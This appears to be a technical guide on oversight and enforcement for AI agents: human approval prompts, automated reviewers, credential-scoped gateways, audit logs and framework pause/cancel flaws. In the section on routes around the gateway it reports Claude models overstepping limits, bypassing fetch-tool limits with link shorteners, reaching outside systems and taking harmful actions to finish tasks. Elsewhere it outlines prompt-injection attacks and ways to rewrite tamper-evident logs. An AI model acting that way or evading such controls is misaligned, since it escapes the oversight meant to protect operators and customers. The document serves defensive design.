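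*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from agents. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own habits. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

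Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Supervising this way can work well for code, which people can usually restore, but it is much less useful for a payment that finishes before anyone can interrupt.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files partly to the way people reviewed actions. In 80 of these reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

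### What reviewers miss

Approval rates don't measure how many dangerous requests get through, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

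An automated classifier, which Anthropic sells as part of its product, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the human testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had missed. They had no data of their own at risk, so people may do better on their own systems, but low stakes alone don't easily explain so large a gap.

In Yan's study, 113 consumers supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these unrequested actions. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. Participants reported a high sense of control under every permission design Yan tested, including the one that blocked the least.

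People respond less to something they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) studied 102 students who installed phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. At first the students rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, and those who saw a changing design rejected 76%. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so a low daily number doesn't prevent habituation. A day without warnings restored some of their attention.

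Harmless notifications can have the same effect. *The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, reports a 2019 online experiment with 600 people. Some saw a security warning after 14 routine notifications, and others saw only the warning. Those who saw the notifications first paid less attention to the warning and complied with it less, especially when the two looked alike. A control test with a picture of a duck ruled out ordinary fatigue as the cause. In three later experiments, reported in *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), the problem was smaller when warnings and notifications looked different or required different responses. The shop's approval screen should therefore look different from its "order shipped" notices.

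### Five people without a break

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each agent raises three requests an hour, and a review takes 30 seconds:

200 × 3 × 30 s = 18,000 s = 5 hours of review per hour.

Five people would have to review continuously, each handling 120 requests an hour. If they spend a quarter of their time on breaks and other work, the company needs seven. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take 1,120 paid hours, or 28 people working 40 hours each. A reviewer at this pace reaches 50 prompts in 25 minutes, and after that many prompts the testers were catching only about one dangerous command in 20.

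Faster reviews require fewer staff but let more unsafe requests through. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers, each using one of four screens, made 960 decisions about agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. We calculated the staffing column from the median review times and the company's 600 requests an hour.

| What the screen showed | Median time | Reviewers needed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
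|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 2.7 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact action | 23.4 s | 3.9 | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Exact action, user's restrictions and full log | 38.6 s | 6.4 | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 33.2 s | 5.5 | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The true staffing needs are probably higher, because a few very long reviews raise the average without changing the median. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be due to chance. The evidence that reviewers need more than a short description is much stronger. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. In ordinary work, dangerous requests are rare, so reviewers have less reason to expect one.

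### Asking less often, and showing more

The company can reduce the reviewers' workload by requiring approval only for actions in the top two tiers. If each agent then made one request every two hours, two and a half reviewers could handle them all, spending 90 seconds on each. But nobody would review the other actions beforehand, so an action wrongly placed in a lower tier would run without approval.

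Standing rules can approve routine cases in advance. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that automatically approves code changes it classifies as low-risk. One agent system at Meta produces about 3,000 changes a week. For each of the agent system's runbooks (repeatable procedures), the approval system considers 60 days of risk history and accepts at most 2,000 changes a day. It permanently bans problematic runbooks. Automatically approved changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but Vaughan notes that the system picks the safest changes to approve.

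The daily limit at Meta is well above normal volume, so it mainly restrains runaway processes. The shop can set a tighter limit. If it allows no more than 50 automatic refunds of $20 a day, a faulty rule can cost at most $1,000 a day. Broad rules offer much less protection. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had allowed every command to a program such as Python, which can run almost anything. The automatic mode ignores these broad rules.

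People may also be reluctant to commit to a rule. Yan let 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved each action separately. When an unrequested action went ahead, 90% of the time it was because a participant approved it at the prompt. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the groups were not fully randomized.

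Automated first review reduces the number of requests that people must review. In Claude Code, a quick model check flags suspicious actions and a slower one reconsiders them. The checks receive the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway them toward approval. In Anthropic's March tests, the checks raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checks identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code refers the decision to a person.

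*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex, in which a separate agent reviews actions that cross the boundary of a restricted workspace. OpenAI reports about 200 times fewer stops for human approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, but on its own this figure is no more informative than the 97% for people. OpenAI warns that the system is not a deterministic security guarantee.

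Even after a model does a good first review, people still make the final decision. In one version of Yan's test, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and sent all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. For the shop, a model could reject a suspicious $500 refund or flag it for closer review, but it shouldn't sign the approval. Anthropic likewise advises against using its classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

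The review screen should show the combined effect of an action and how to undo it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows when the user had allowed only totals. For order 1182, the screen could show that the customer has already received $300, that this refund would bring the total to $800, and that the shop can't recall the money afterwards. The shop could also hold approved refunds for ten minutes so that staff can cancel them.

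Such summaries take work to build, and reviewers may trust a wrong one. The program behind Hossain and colleagues' screen detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved as many unsafe requests with the summary as with the plain log (7 of 30 each).

A second approver doubles the review time and adds the wait for another person. If each reviewer independently approved 24% of unsafe requests, both would approve about 6%. If each approved 86%, as the testers did, both would still approve 75%. Real reviewers aren't independent, since they see the same screen and each may rely on the other to check it. Two-person approval therefore suits rare, expensive actions such as the $50,000 refund, where both people can take ten minutes.

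The program must make sure that two different people approve the same refund. An example in Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* rejects a second approval from the same user. However, the function takes the user's name as an input, so whoever calls it could supply two names. The shop should require signatures on the same digest from two different registered keys, and let either person stop the refund.

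### Silence and emergencies

A request that nobody answers must count as refused. Suppose four reviewers handle 480 of the company's 600 hourly requests. If unanswered requests were approved by default, the other 120 would go ahead unread, and that number would grow whenever the reviewers fell further behind. An attacker could also get a request approved by flooding the queue or waiting until the office closed.

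Refusing by default delays legitimate work, so the system needs a way to find someone who can answer. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 hours and stops the task with an error after seven days without an answer. The shop would want shorter times for refunds. The shop should also record "no answer" separately from "no", so that a worker can propose the refund again after a missed deadline but can't keep asking after a person rejects it.

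Some emergencies can't wait for two people to approve an action. If someone steals the shop's payment password at 3 a.m., one employee on call may have to replace it alone. Engineers call this kind of emergency path "break-glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. The course at UT Austin requires logging, stronger proof of identity and a later review whenever someone uses it.

For the shop, the employee could sign in with a separate hardware key, write down a reason and approve only the password replacement. The approval would expire after 15 minutes. The gateway would alert the owner at once and keep its record where the employee can't change it, and someone else would review the case the next working day. Agents should have no access to this emergency path, because an agent that treats a slow reviewer as an emergency could approve its own work. If employees use the path every week, the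 ordinary process is probably too slow or requires two people too often.

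## The gateway for side effects

Complete mediation is the principle that a program must check every access, including those made during recovery and maintenance. Even an employee replacing a stolen password should therefore have to go through the gateway. The principle also discourages programs from reusing the result of an earlier check, because permission may have changed since.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a reference monitor, a component that makes such checks. It stands between programs and the resources they request, and compares each request with a list of what the user may do. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. The main threat was a user with legitimate access who wrote hostile programs. An agent with legitimate access can pose a similar threat if it reads a stranger's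 email and follows hostile instructions in it.

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that makes the checks:

| Requirement | Reason | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tamper with it | A check that users can change protects nothing | Agents can't edit the gateway's code, rules or records |
| Every request passes through it | Any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security system and needs the same scrutiny | Agents have no other way to pay a refund |
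| It is small enough to analyze and test completely | Otherwise nobody can know that it always works | The gateway is ordinary code with a short list of operations |

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off, even when it was acting for a user. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

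A gateway for agents can be much smaller. The control layer in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules. But the gateway program is only part of what a company has to trust. In their KedgeFlow gateway design, He and Yu also count the people who write the policy, the service that issues approvals, the database that records their use, and the program that supplies credentials.

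### Agents without credentials

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a credential determines what an agent can reach but doesn't define its assignment. For example, Worker A has to refund one order, but the shop's payment password would let it refund all of them.

The problem grows when agents delegate. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controls a sub-agent, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A sub-agent that had inherited a shared credential could take all 8,100. When a separate program, a broker, issued a credential for each delegated task, the sub-agent could take 1.5 on average. This result mostly follows from the setup, and both researchers work for a company that sells such controls. Still, it shows that each service added to the environment increases the number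 of actions an attacker can take with a shared credential, but not with a credential issued for one task.

Developers can't assume that their software restricts delegated authority. Dantuluri and Sundi found that three common libraries for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't do so by default. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

Running an agent's tools separately can keep credentials from the agent. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform, puts the agent and each tool server in containers with separate files and processes, and gives a credential only to the container that needs it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a commercial vault in which the agent's code names a connection and the vault adds the credential. The agent completed an authenticated request without holding a reusable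 credential, and unrelated addresses received none. The test made only read-only requests to outside services.

Hiding the password prevents its theft but not its misuse. If the vault sends any refund that Worker A requests, Worker A can empty the account without seeing the password. The component that adds the password must therefore also check the action, or accept requests only from a component that does.

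Some gateways only decide whether to allow an action. By default, *aiAuthZ* returns "allow" or "deny" and the agent's program carries out any allowed action, so that program needs access to the target service. An optional component sends the request itself and obtains the credential only after authorization. The shop needs a gateway that sends requests in this way.

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) also let only a trusted program, the executor, call outside services. The executor recomputes a digest of the complete request, including the recipient and the session, and refuses the request if the agent has changed any of it since approval. They add that checking a request's inputs can't replace controlling access, because some operations have no inputs to check.

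They tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two benchmarks in which an attacker tries to redirect an agent:

| Measure | No protection | Faramesh | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 31.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Successful attacks, Agent Security Bench | 91.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack, Agent Security Bench | 0.9% | 3.7% | 88.9% |

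Faramesh, another defense in the comparison, stopped every attack on the second benchmark but finished almost none of the work. SecureClaw's refusals include a safe next step, such as saving a draft and asking for approval, which may explain part of the difference. The drop in harmless tasks completed on AgentDojo is a real drawback. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the attack rates without protection probably overstate the danger with current models.

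A gateway that controls only side effects doesn't protect the data agents read. On a third benchmark, which measures leaks of private data, Faramesh left the leak rate at 94%, the same as with no protection. SecureClaw reduced it to 3.2% by giving the agent a reference number and a short summary instead of the raw data. The shop could likewise let Worker A refer to "original card" without showing it the card number.

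### Eight steps for one refund

Suppose the staff member has approved the $500 refund, and a worker now submits it with the approval. The gateway carries out these steps:

```
execute(request, approval)
    1  identify the caller from its certificate
    2  put the request in canonical form
       refuse unless it matches the saved refund
    3  refuse unless policy allows this refund for this task

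    in one transaction:
    4  refuse unless the caller and token match the lease,
           and now < lease.expires
    5  refuse unless the approval passes every check
       mark the approval as used
       write "sending" in the log

    6  obtain a credential for this refund
    7  send the saved refund with its idempotency key
    8  store the receipt
```

**Step 1** identifies the calling program. Agyn's platform gives each agent its own certificate when it starts, so the gateway can identify the agent before reading its request. Identifying the person behind the request is harder, because an agent's program could name anyone. In *aiAuthZ*, users sign each message they send, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message in the session. Neither method shows that the agent can be trusted, since, as He and Yu note, an attacker may control an agent that has identified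 itself correctly.

Step 2 depends on requests with a fixed structure. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* accepts both free shell commands and structured records that name an operation from a fixed list. With a structured record, the checking program doesn't have to work out what a shell command would do. The shop's gateway should therefore offer a "refund" operation, with fields for the order and the amount, instead of a "run command" operation.

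**Step 3** applies the shop's rules to this task. Worker A's task concerns order 1182, so the gateway can refuse a refund on order 1183 even though the payment password would allow it. The gateway can also replace a requested action with a safer one. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes and gives each a safe default. A large refund becomes a draft for a person to approve, a change to existing data becomes a preview, and a deletion becomes a log entry describing the proposal.

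Chen also assigns a risk value to each action and subtracts it from a budget. The limit that separates small refunds from large ones doesn't change with the remaining budget, so a company with plenty left can't start treating a $5,000 refund as a small one. In a test on a live database with a low budget, these controls prevented any loss from three models. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a refusal, so a gateway may also need to limit repeated proposals.

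Steps 4 and 5 share one transaction. Otherwise, a late request from Worker A could use up the approval that Worker B needs before the lease check refuses the request.

**Step 6** produces a credential that is as narrow as the target service allows. KedgeFlow exchanges the caller's credential for one that works only at the target service, and never forwards the caller's own. Some payment services may not offer a credential limited to a single refund, so the gateway must use a broader one and the first five steps provide all the protection.

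Steps 7 and 8 send the refund request and record the reply. "Sent" and "paid" need separate entries because a missing reply leaves it unknown whether the refund was paid.

The gateway stops each of the main failures at a different point:

| What happens | Where it stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A wakes up and submits the refund with token 7, after Worker B has claimed the task | Step 4 | The token on record is 8 |
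| A worker submits $5,000 in place of the saved $500 | Step 2 | The request doesn't match the saved refund |
| A worker proposes a new $5,000 refund and attaches the approval for $500 | Step 5, or Step 3 if it breaks a limit | The approval has a different digest |
| A worker submits the same refund and approval again | Step 5 | The approval is no longer unused |

### If the gateway sends first

Suppose a programmer moves the sending step ahead of the transaction, so that failed payments don't use up approvals. The gateway pays $500 and crashes before marking the approval as used. Worker B finds a valid approval and no record of a payment, and submits the refund again. Only the idempotency key can then prevent a second payment, provided the payment service still honors it.

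If the steps run in the correct order, a crash between them leaves a used approval and a refund that may not have been issued. The customer has to wait while somebody checks, but the shop can fix the problem, whereas it may never recover a duplicate payment.

The component that sends the refund should also record that the approval has been used. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* gives this job to the executor so that the approval can't be reused if a failure occurs later, when the system closes out the action.

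He and Yu examined their own program for places where a crash would leave the outcome unclear, and found five. Applied to the refund, they look like this:

| The gateway crashes after | What the record shows | What the shop doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming the approval | Claimed, not sent | Whether a process that only seemed dead will still send the refund |
| Obtaining the credential | Claimed, not sent | The same, and a working credential now exists |
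| Giving final permission to send | Permission given | Whether the request ever left |
| Contacting the payment service | Permission given | Whether the service paid |
| Receiving the reply | Permission given | What the reply said |

The approval stays used in all five cases. Even "claimed, not sent" doesn't prove that nothing happened, so the gateway can't safely hand the approval back. He and Yu found these cases by reading the code and didn't test them by crashing the program at each point. The program can't yet recover from every case by itself.

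### KedgeFlow

KedgeFlow borrows its structure from OpenFlow, a standard for computer networks in which a central controller sets the rules and separate switches apply them to traffic. He and Yu divide an agent system into three parts, which they call planes:

| Part | What it does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plane | Reasons, plans and proposes actions; nobody trusts it | Workers A and B |
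| Control plane | Sets policy, weighs evidence, issues permission and tracks outcomes | Policy service, approval service and orchestrator |
| Enforcement plane | Checks each request, holds the credentials and calls the target service | Gateway |

After the control plane accepts a proposal, it issues a grant, which is a signed permission for one exact action. Each grant draws on a single-use allowance. If the control plane replaces an unused grant, the replacement draws on the same allowance. Before it sends the request, the gateway checks the grant, claims the allowance, obtains a credential, and then checks again that the policy and the task's owner haven't changed.

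He and Yu prove two properties of this design. The first is that **at most one attempt can claim an allowance**. As with single-use approvals, the database checks and changes the allowance in one step, so a second claim always fails. Likewise, if a replacement grant comes before the claim, the old grant stops working, and if the claim comes first, the control plane can no longer replace the grant. The property holds only if all grants and claims go through one reliable record and nobody restores an old copy of it.

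The second property concerns every request that the gateway sends. **Each one has a matching grant, a successful claim and a final permission, in that order:**

claim ≺ final permission ≺ sending

Here ≺ means "comes before". The claim and the final permission must belong to the same attempt, and the grant must match the caller, the action and all its details. The property holds even if an attacker controls everything the agent proposes, provided that the control plane issues grants honestly, nobody can forge a signature, and every protected action goes through the gateway.

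Neither property guarantees that the target service makes the change exactly once. The first also applies to each allowance separately, so if the control plane mistakenly creates two allowances for the same refund, the gateway can send it twice.

Separate approvals can also conflict. In He and Yu's example, a service runs on three servers and needs at least two. Two agents each receive permission to take a different server offline. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they leave only one server running. KedgeFlow doesn't yet include the shared reservations that would prevent this.

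#### Three levels of enforcement at the target

What the gateway can promise about a condition depends on the target service. He and Yu define three levels:

| Level | When somebody checks the condition | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | The target checks it in the same step as the change | The ticket database closes a ticket only if it is still at version 8 |
| B | The gateway checks it just before sending | The gateway confirms that the customer's bank hasn't reversed the payment |
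| C | The system learns the result only after the target accepts the request | The shop finds out later that an email reached the wrong person |

A level applies to one condition on one action, not to a whole product. If the payment service itself refuses to refund more than the customer paid, the refund is at Level A for that limit, but it is at Level B for a fact that only the shop can check. Level A also requires every program that can change the record to use the same check. An idempotency key alone doesn't raise the level, because it identifies a request without checking any condition.

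#### What the tests covered

To test single use, He and Yu had 32 or 128 clients compete for each allowance. The clients made 6,560 claims for 82 allowances. Exactly one claim per allowance succeeded, and the database refused the other 6,478. These tests covered only the claim step and sent nothing to a target.

Twelve further scenarios tested the gateway itself. The action was to take a simulated server out of service. The table shows five of the scenarios.

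| Scenario | Grants issued | Claims | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document tells the agent to remove a protected server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent changes the details after approval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 copies of a valid call arrive together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The reply gets lost and the agent calls again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The policy wrongly permits a harmful action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth scenario, the agent gave its second call a new request number, but the gateway still refused it because the allowance was gone. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown, although the simulated target had made the change.

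In the last scenario, He and Yu deliberately wrote a policy that was too permissive, and the harmful action passed every check. A gateway can check that an action matches its permission, but it can't check whether that permission should have been given. If the shop had a rule that allowed refunds to any card, a gateway would not make that rule less dangerous.

The tests support the logic of the design more than its use in a real company. All three copies of the database ran on one workstation, and nobody crashed or disconnected them. The simulated target checked its condition and made the change in one step, which a real payment service may not do. A script played the compromised agent, so the tests don't measure how often an attack on a model would succeed. The policy check was a small test program, because He and Yu haven't yet built the service that would weigh evidence and issue grants.

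### The audit log

The gateway's log should let somebody reconstruct the refund without asking Worker A. For order 1182, it needs these entries:

| What to record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The refund in canonical form, and its digest | Exactly what the worker asked for |
| The worker, the task and the lease token | Which worker submitted the refund, and whether it still held the task |
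| The policy version and the facts checked | Why the gateway allowed or refused it |
| The signed approval | Who agreed, and to what |
| The times of the claim, the sending and the reply | How far the refund got before any failure |
| The idempotency key and the payment service's reply | Which payment in the other company's records belongs to this refund |

The log should also include refused requests, since a series of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. It should leave out passwords and full card numbers, because they would make the log a target for theft.

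Recording the policy version lets auditors check old decisions. Chen requires the controls to produce the same result whenever they receive the same proposal, facts and rules. An auditor who has all three can therefore rerun a decision, which isn't possible with a log that contains only "allowed".

#### Finding deleted entries

Somebody who pays a false refund may try to delete its entry afterwards. The gateway can make this visible by including the previous entry's digest in the calculation of each new one:

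dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Suppose entry 41 records the approval, entry 42 the sending of the refund and entry 43 the payment service's reply. If someone deletes entry 42, an auditor who recomputes the chain will get H(d₄₁ ‖ entry 43), where H is the digest function and ‖ joins two texts. The result won't match the stored d₄₃. Changing the amount in entry 42 also causes a mismatch.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can get around this, because computing the digests requires no secret. They can delete entry 42 and recalculate every digest after it. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, since the shorter chain is still valid. The gateway must therefore regularly send its latest digest somewhere the log's administrators don't control. *aiAuthZ*, which chains its log in this way, acknowledges that without an outside copy nobody could detect a complete rewrite. If the shop's gateway sends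 the digest hourly, someone could still alter up to an hour of recent entries unnoticed.

A customer may have a legal right to have personal data deleted, which seems to conflict with a permanent log. *aiAuthZ* encrypts sensitive contents and can erase them without removing the row. This keeps the chain intact as long as the chained digest doesn't depend directly on the erased contents. For example, the shop could chain a digest of the encrypted data and keep that digest after erasing the data.

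The chain can't reveal an entry that the gateway never wrote, which is another reason for the gateway to write "sending" before it sends anything. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the gateway denies an action if it can't reach the evidence store.

#### The agent's own account

Worker A's statement that it paid the refund isn't evidence that it did. Li's tests showed that an agent can honestly report one refund when the customer has received two. An attacker who controls the agent can also control what it reports.

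The shop can still keep these statements in a field marked as the agent's own. They are useful when they differ from the gateway's log. If Worker A reports a refund that isn't in the log, either the report is wrong or the money went out some other way. Checking the payment service's list of refunds should show which happened.

### What six national cyber agencies ask for

On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, available as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), doesn't prescribe a gateway like the shop's, but many of its recommendations correspond to parts of one:

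| Recommendation | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Use a central service to verify identity and authorization for each request | Steps 1 to 5 |
| Issue credentials only when needed for high-impact actions | Step 6 |
| Require signatures on authorized commands | The signed approval |
| Keep unified audit logs of exchanges between agents | Needs more than the gateway's log, which covers only side effects |
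| Give agents no write access to logs | The gateway writes the log and agents can't change it |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them | The owner reviews each request |
| Compare agents' reports with system logs, using independent monitors | A separate program compares Worker A's reports, the gateway's log and the payment service's list |

Two invented scenarios in the guidance explain some of these rules. In one, a company gives an agent broad write access to install software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. In the other, a purchasing agent has wide access to money, email and contracts, and the company checked its permissions only at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs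 look normal because every action ran under the agent's trusted name. Requiring a matching approval in the log for each payment would have made the false ones stand out.

Most of the recommendations are a single line, without test results or instructions for implementing them. They offer little guidance on harder refund cases, such as a lost reply or two workers with the same approval. The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a cautious reading of that advice, the shop would let its agents look up orders and draft refunds, but have its staff pay a $500 refund.

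The agencies warn against relying on any single security mechanism. A gateway puts all the checks in one place, so one bug in it can affect every refund. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* adds its checks to those of the target service instead of replacing them. If the payment company lets the shop set a daily refund limit on its account, the shop should set one there too, because that limit will still apply if the gateway fails to enforce its own.

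## Routes around the gateway, outages and delay

A gateway can check only the requests that reach it. Suppose the shop moves its payment password into the gateway but accidentally leaves a copy in a script that staff once used for bulk refunds. If Worker A can run that script, it can pay $500 without a lease, an approval or a log entry, and the gateway will show no sign of a problem.

### Finding the other routes

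He and Yu list the routes that a company has to find and restrict before it can rely on their KedgeFlow gateway. They include direct connections to the target service, credentials that a command line can reach, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrators' programs and access tokens that one program inherits from another. A check inside the agent's own program closes none of them. For the shop, the main gaps might look like this:

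| Gap | Example in the shop | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover credential | An old script contains the payment password | Give the gateway a new password and cancel the old one |
| Direct network access | Worker A's machine can connect to any website | Block outbound traffic except to the gateway and the model's provider |
| Shell tool | Worker A can start any program on its machine | Run the tool where it has no credentials and no outside connections |
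| Agent with wider rights | A maintenance agent pays refunds when another agent asks | Send that agent's refunds through the gateway too |

Canceling the old password works better than deleting the script, because it also disables copies that nobody has found.

The shop should start its inventory at the payment service rather than with its own agents, listing every key, user account and connected program that can pay a refund, with a named owner for each. Only the gateway and the emergency account should keep that right. The list goes out of date as soon as someone connects a new program, so the shop has to repeat the inventory.

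Removing an agent's credentials doesn't stop it from using a service that accepts requests from anyone. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about a homicide through a police department's website, leaving the name and contact fields blank. The form needed no password. A browser given to an agent for reading often also lets it submit forms.

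A limit inside one tool is also weaker than a limit on the network. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases in the report as minimal.

### A boundary that nobody had checked

Blocking outbound traffic protects the shop only if the block is actually in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside computer systems during security tests, in environments built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they didn't have to break out of the environments.

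Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration. The open connection doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, because Anthropic also found that they tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

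Anthropic now asks its testing partners to start security tests with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model itself, the keys for that connection stay outside the test environment, and testers verify the configuration before every evaluation. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that it has no access. If that claim is false, the model has a reason to doubt that the systems it finds are real.

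The shop can copy the verification step with a short program that runs inside Worker A's environment before the agent starts. The program tries to connect to the payment service and to an ordinary website. If either connection succeeds, the agent doesn't start and the program alerts someone. A test from an administrator's laptop would be much less useful, because the laptop may be on a network with different rules.

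### A pause that stops only one branch

A shop can close all these routes and still put its approval check in the wrong place. Agent frameworks such as OpenAI's Agents SDK can pause a run for approval, but other actions may still happen during the pause.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this assumption on six open-source frameworks. The test programs used no language model, so the results depended only on the frameworks. In five of them, the pause stopped the branch that had asked for approval, but a parallel branch in the same step still acted. The five were LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no pause to test.

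In the shop, Worker A might propose the refund and an email confirming it in the same step. The staff member sees a paused run and rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email.

Answering an approval request faster would not stop parallel actions in the same step from running first. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause. All 577 parallel actions in the same step as the pause ran before anyone could answer. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, and neither did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval.

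Frameworks run branches in parallel to save time, and Khan lets their maintainers decide whether this behavior is a bug. Khan objects that an operator who sees "paused" will reasonably expect more than the framework delivers.

Khan ran four live models on LangGraph to see whether they would trigger the problem, using three tasks likely to produce parallel actions. An action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

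| Model | Action ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 runs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 runs |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 runs |

The differences come from how often each model requested the actions together. Whenever a model did, LangGraph ran one of the actions during the pause. DeepSeek never requested them together.

These rates are much too high for ordinary work. On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, models usually looked things up in parallel and then made one change at a time. Khan found that Claude never made two changes in the same turn, and that GPT-4o did so in 9 of the 52 turns where it changed something. None of these turns combined a change with a lookup.

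The task matters as well as the model, though. On five jobs that required two separate changes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. But an organization that relies on its model to act in sequence could lose that protection at the next model update, without an error message.

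### Work that carries on after a stop

Canceling a run can fail in a similar way. Khan canceled a run in each of the five Python frameworks while a tool was working in a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. Each framework reported the cancellation, but the tool then made its change anyway. In three of the frameworks, Khan also tested tools that Python can interrupt, and those tools stopped properly. The operator can't tell from the screen which kind of tool is running.

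The results for timeouts varied more. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, a change could happen after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI kept its caller waiting past the deadline and still made the change. LlamaIndex passed the test. OpenAI's library doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is sensible because the developer learns about the problem while writing the program.

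Resuming a run can also repeat work. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, as its documentation describes, so in these tests a change made earlier in that step happened twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's library keep the completed work and didn't repeat it in the tests.

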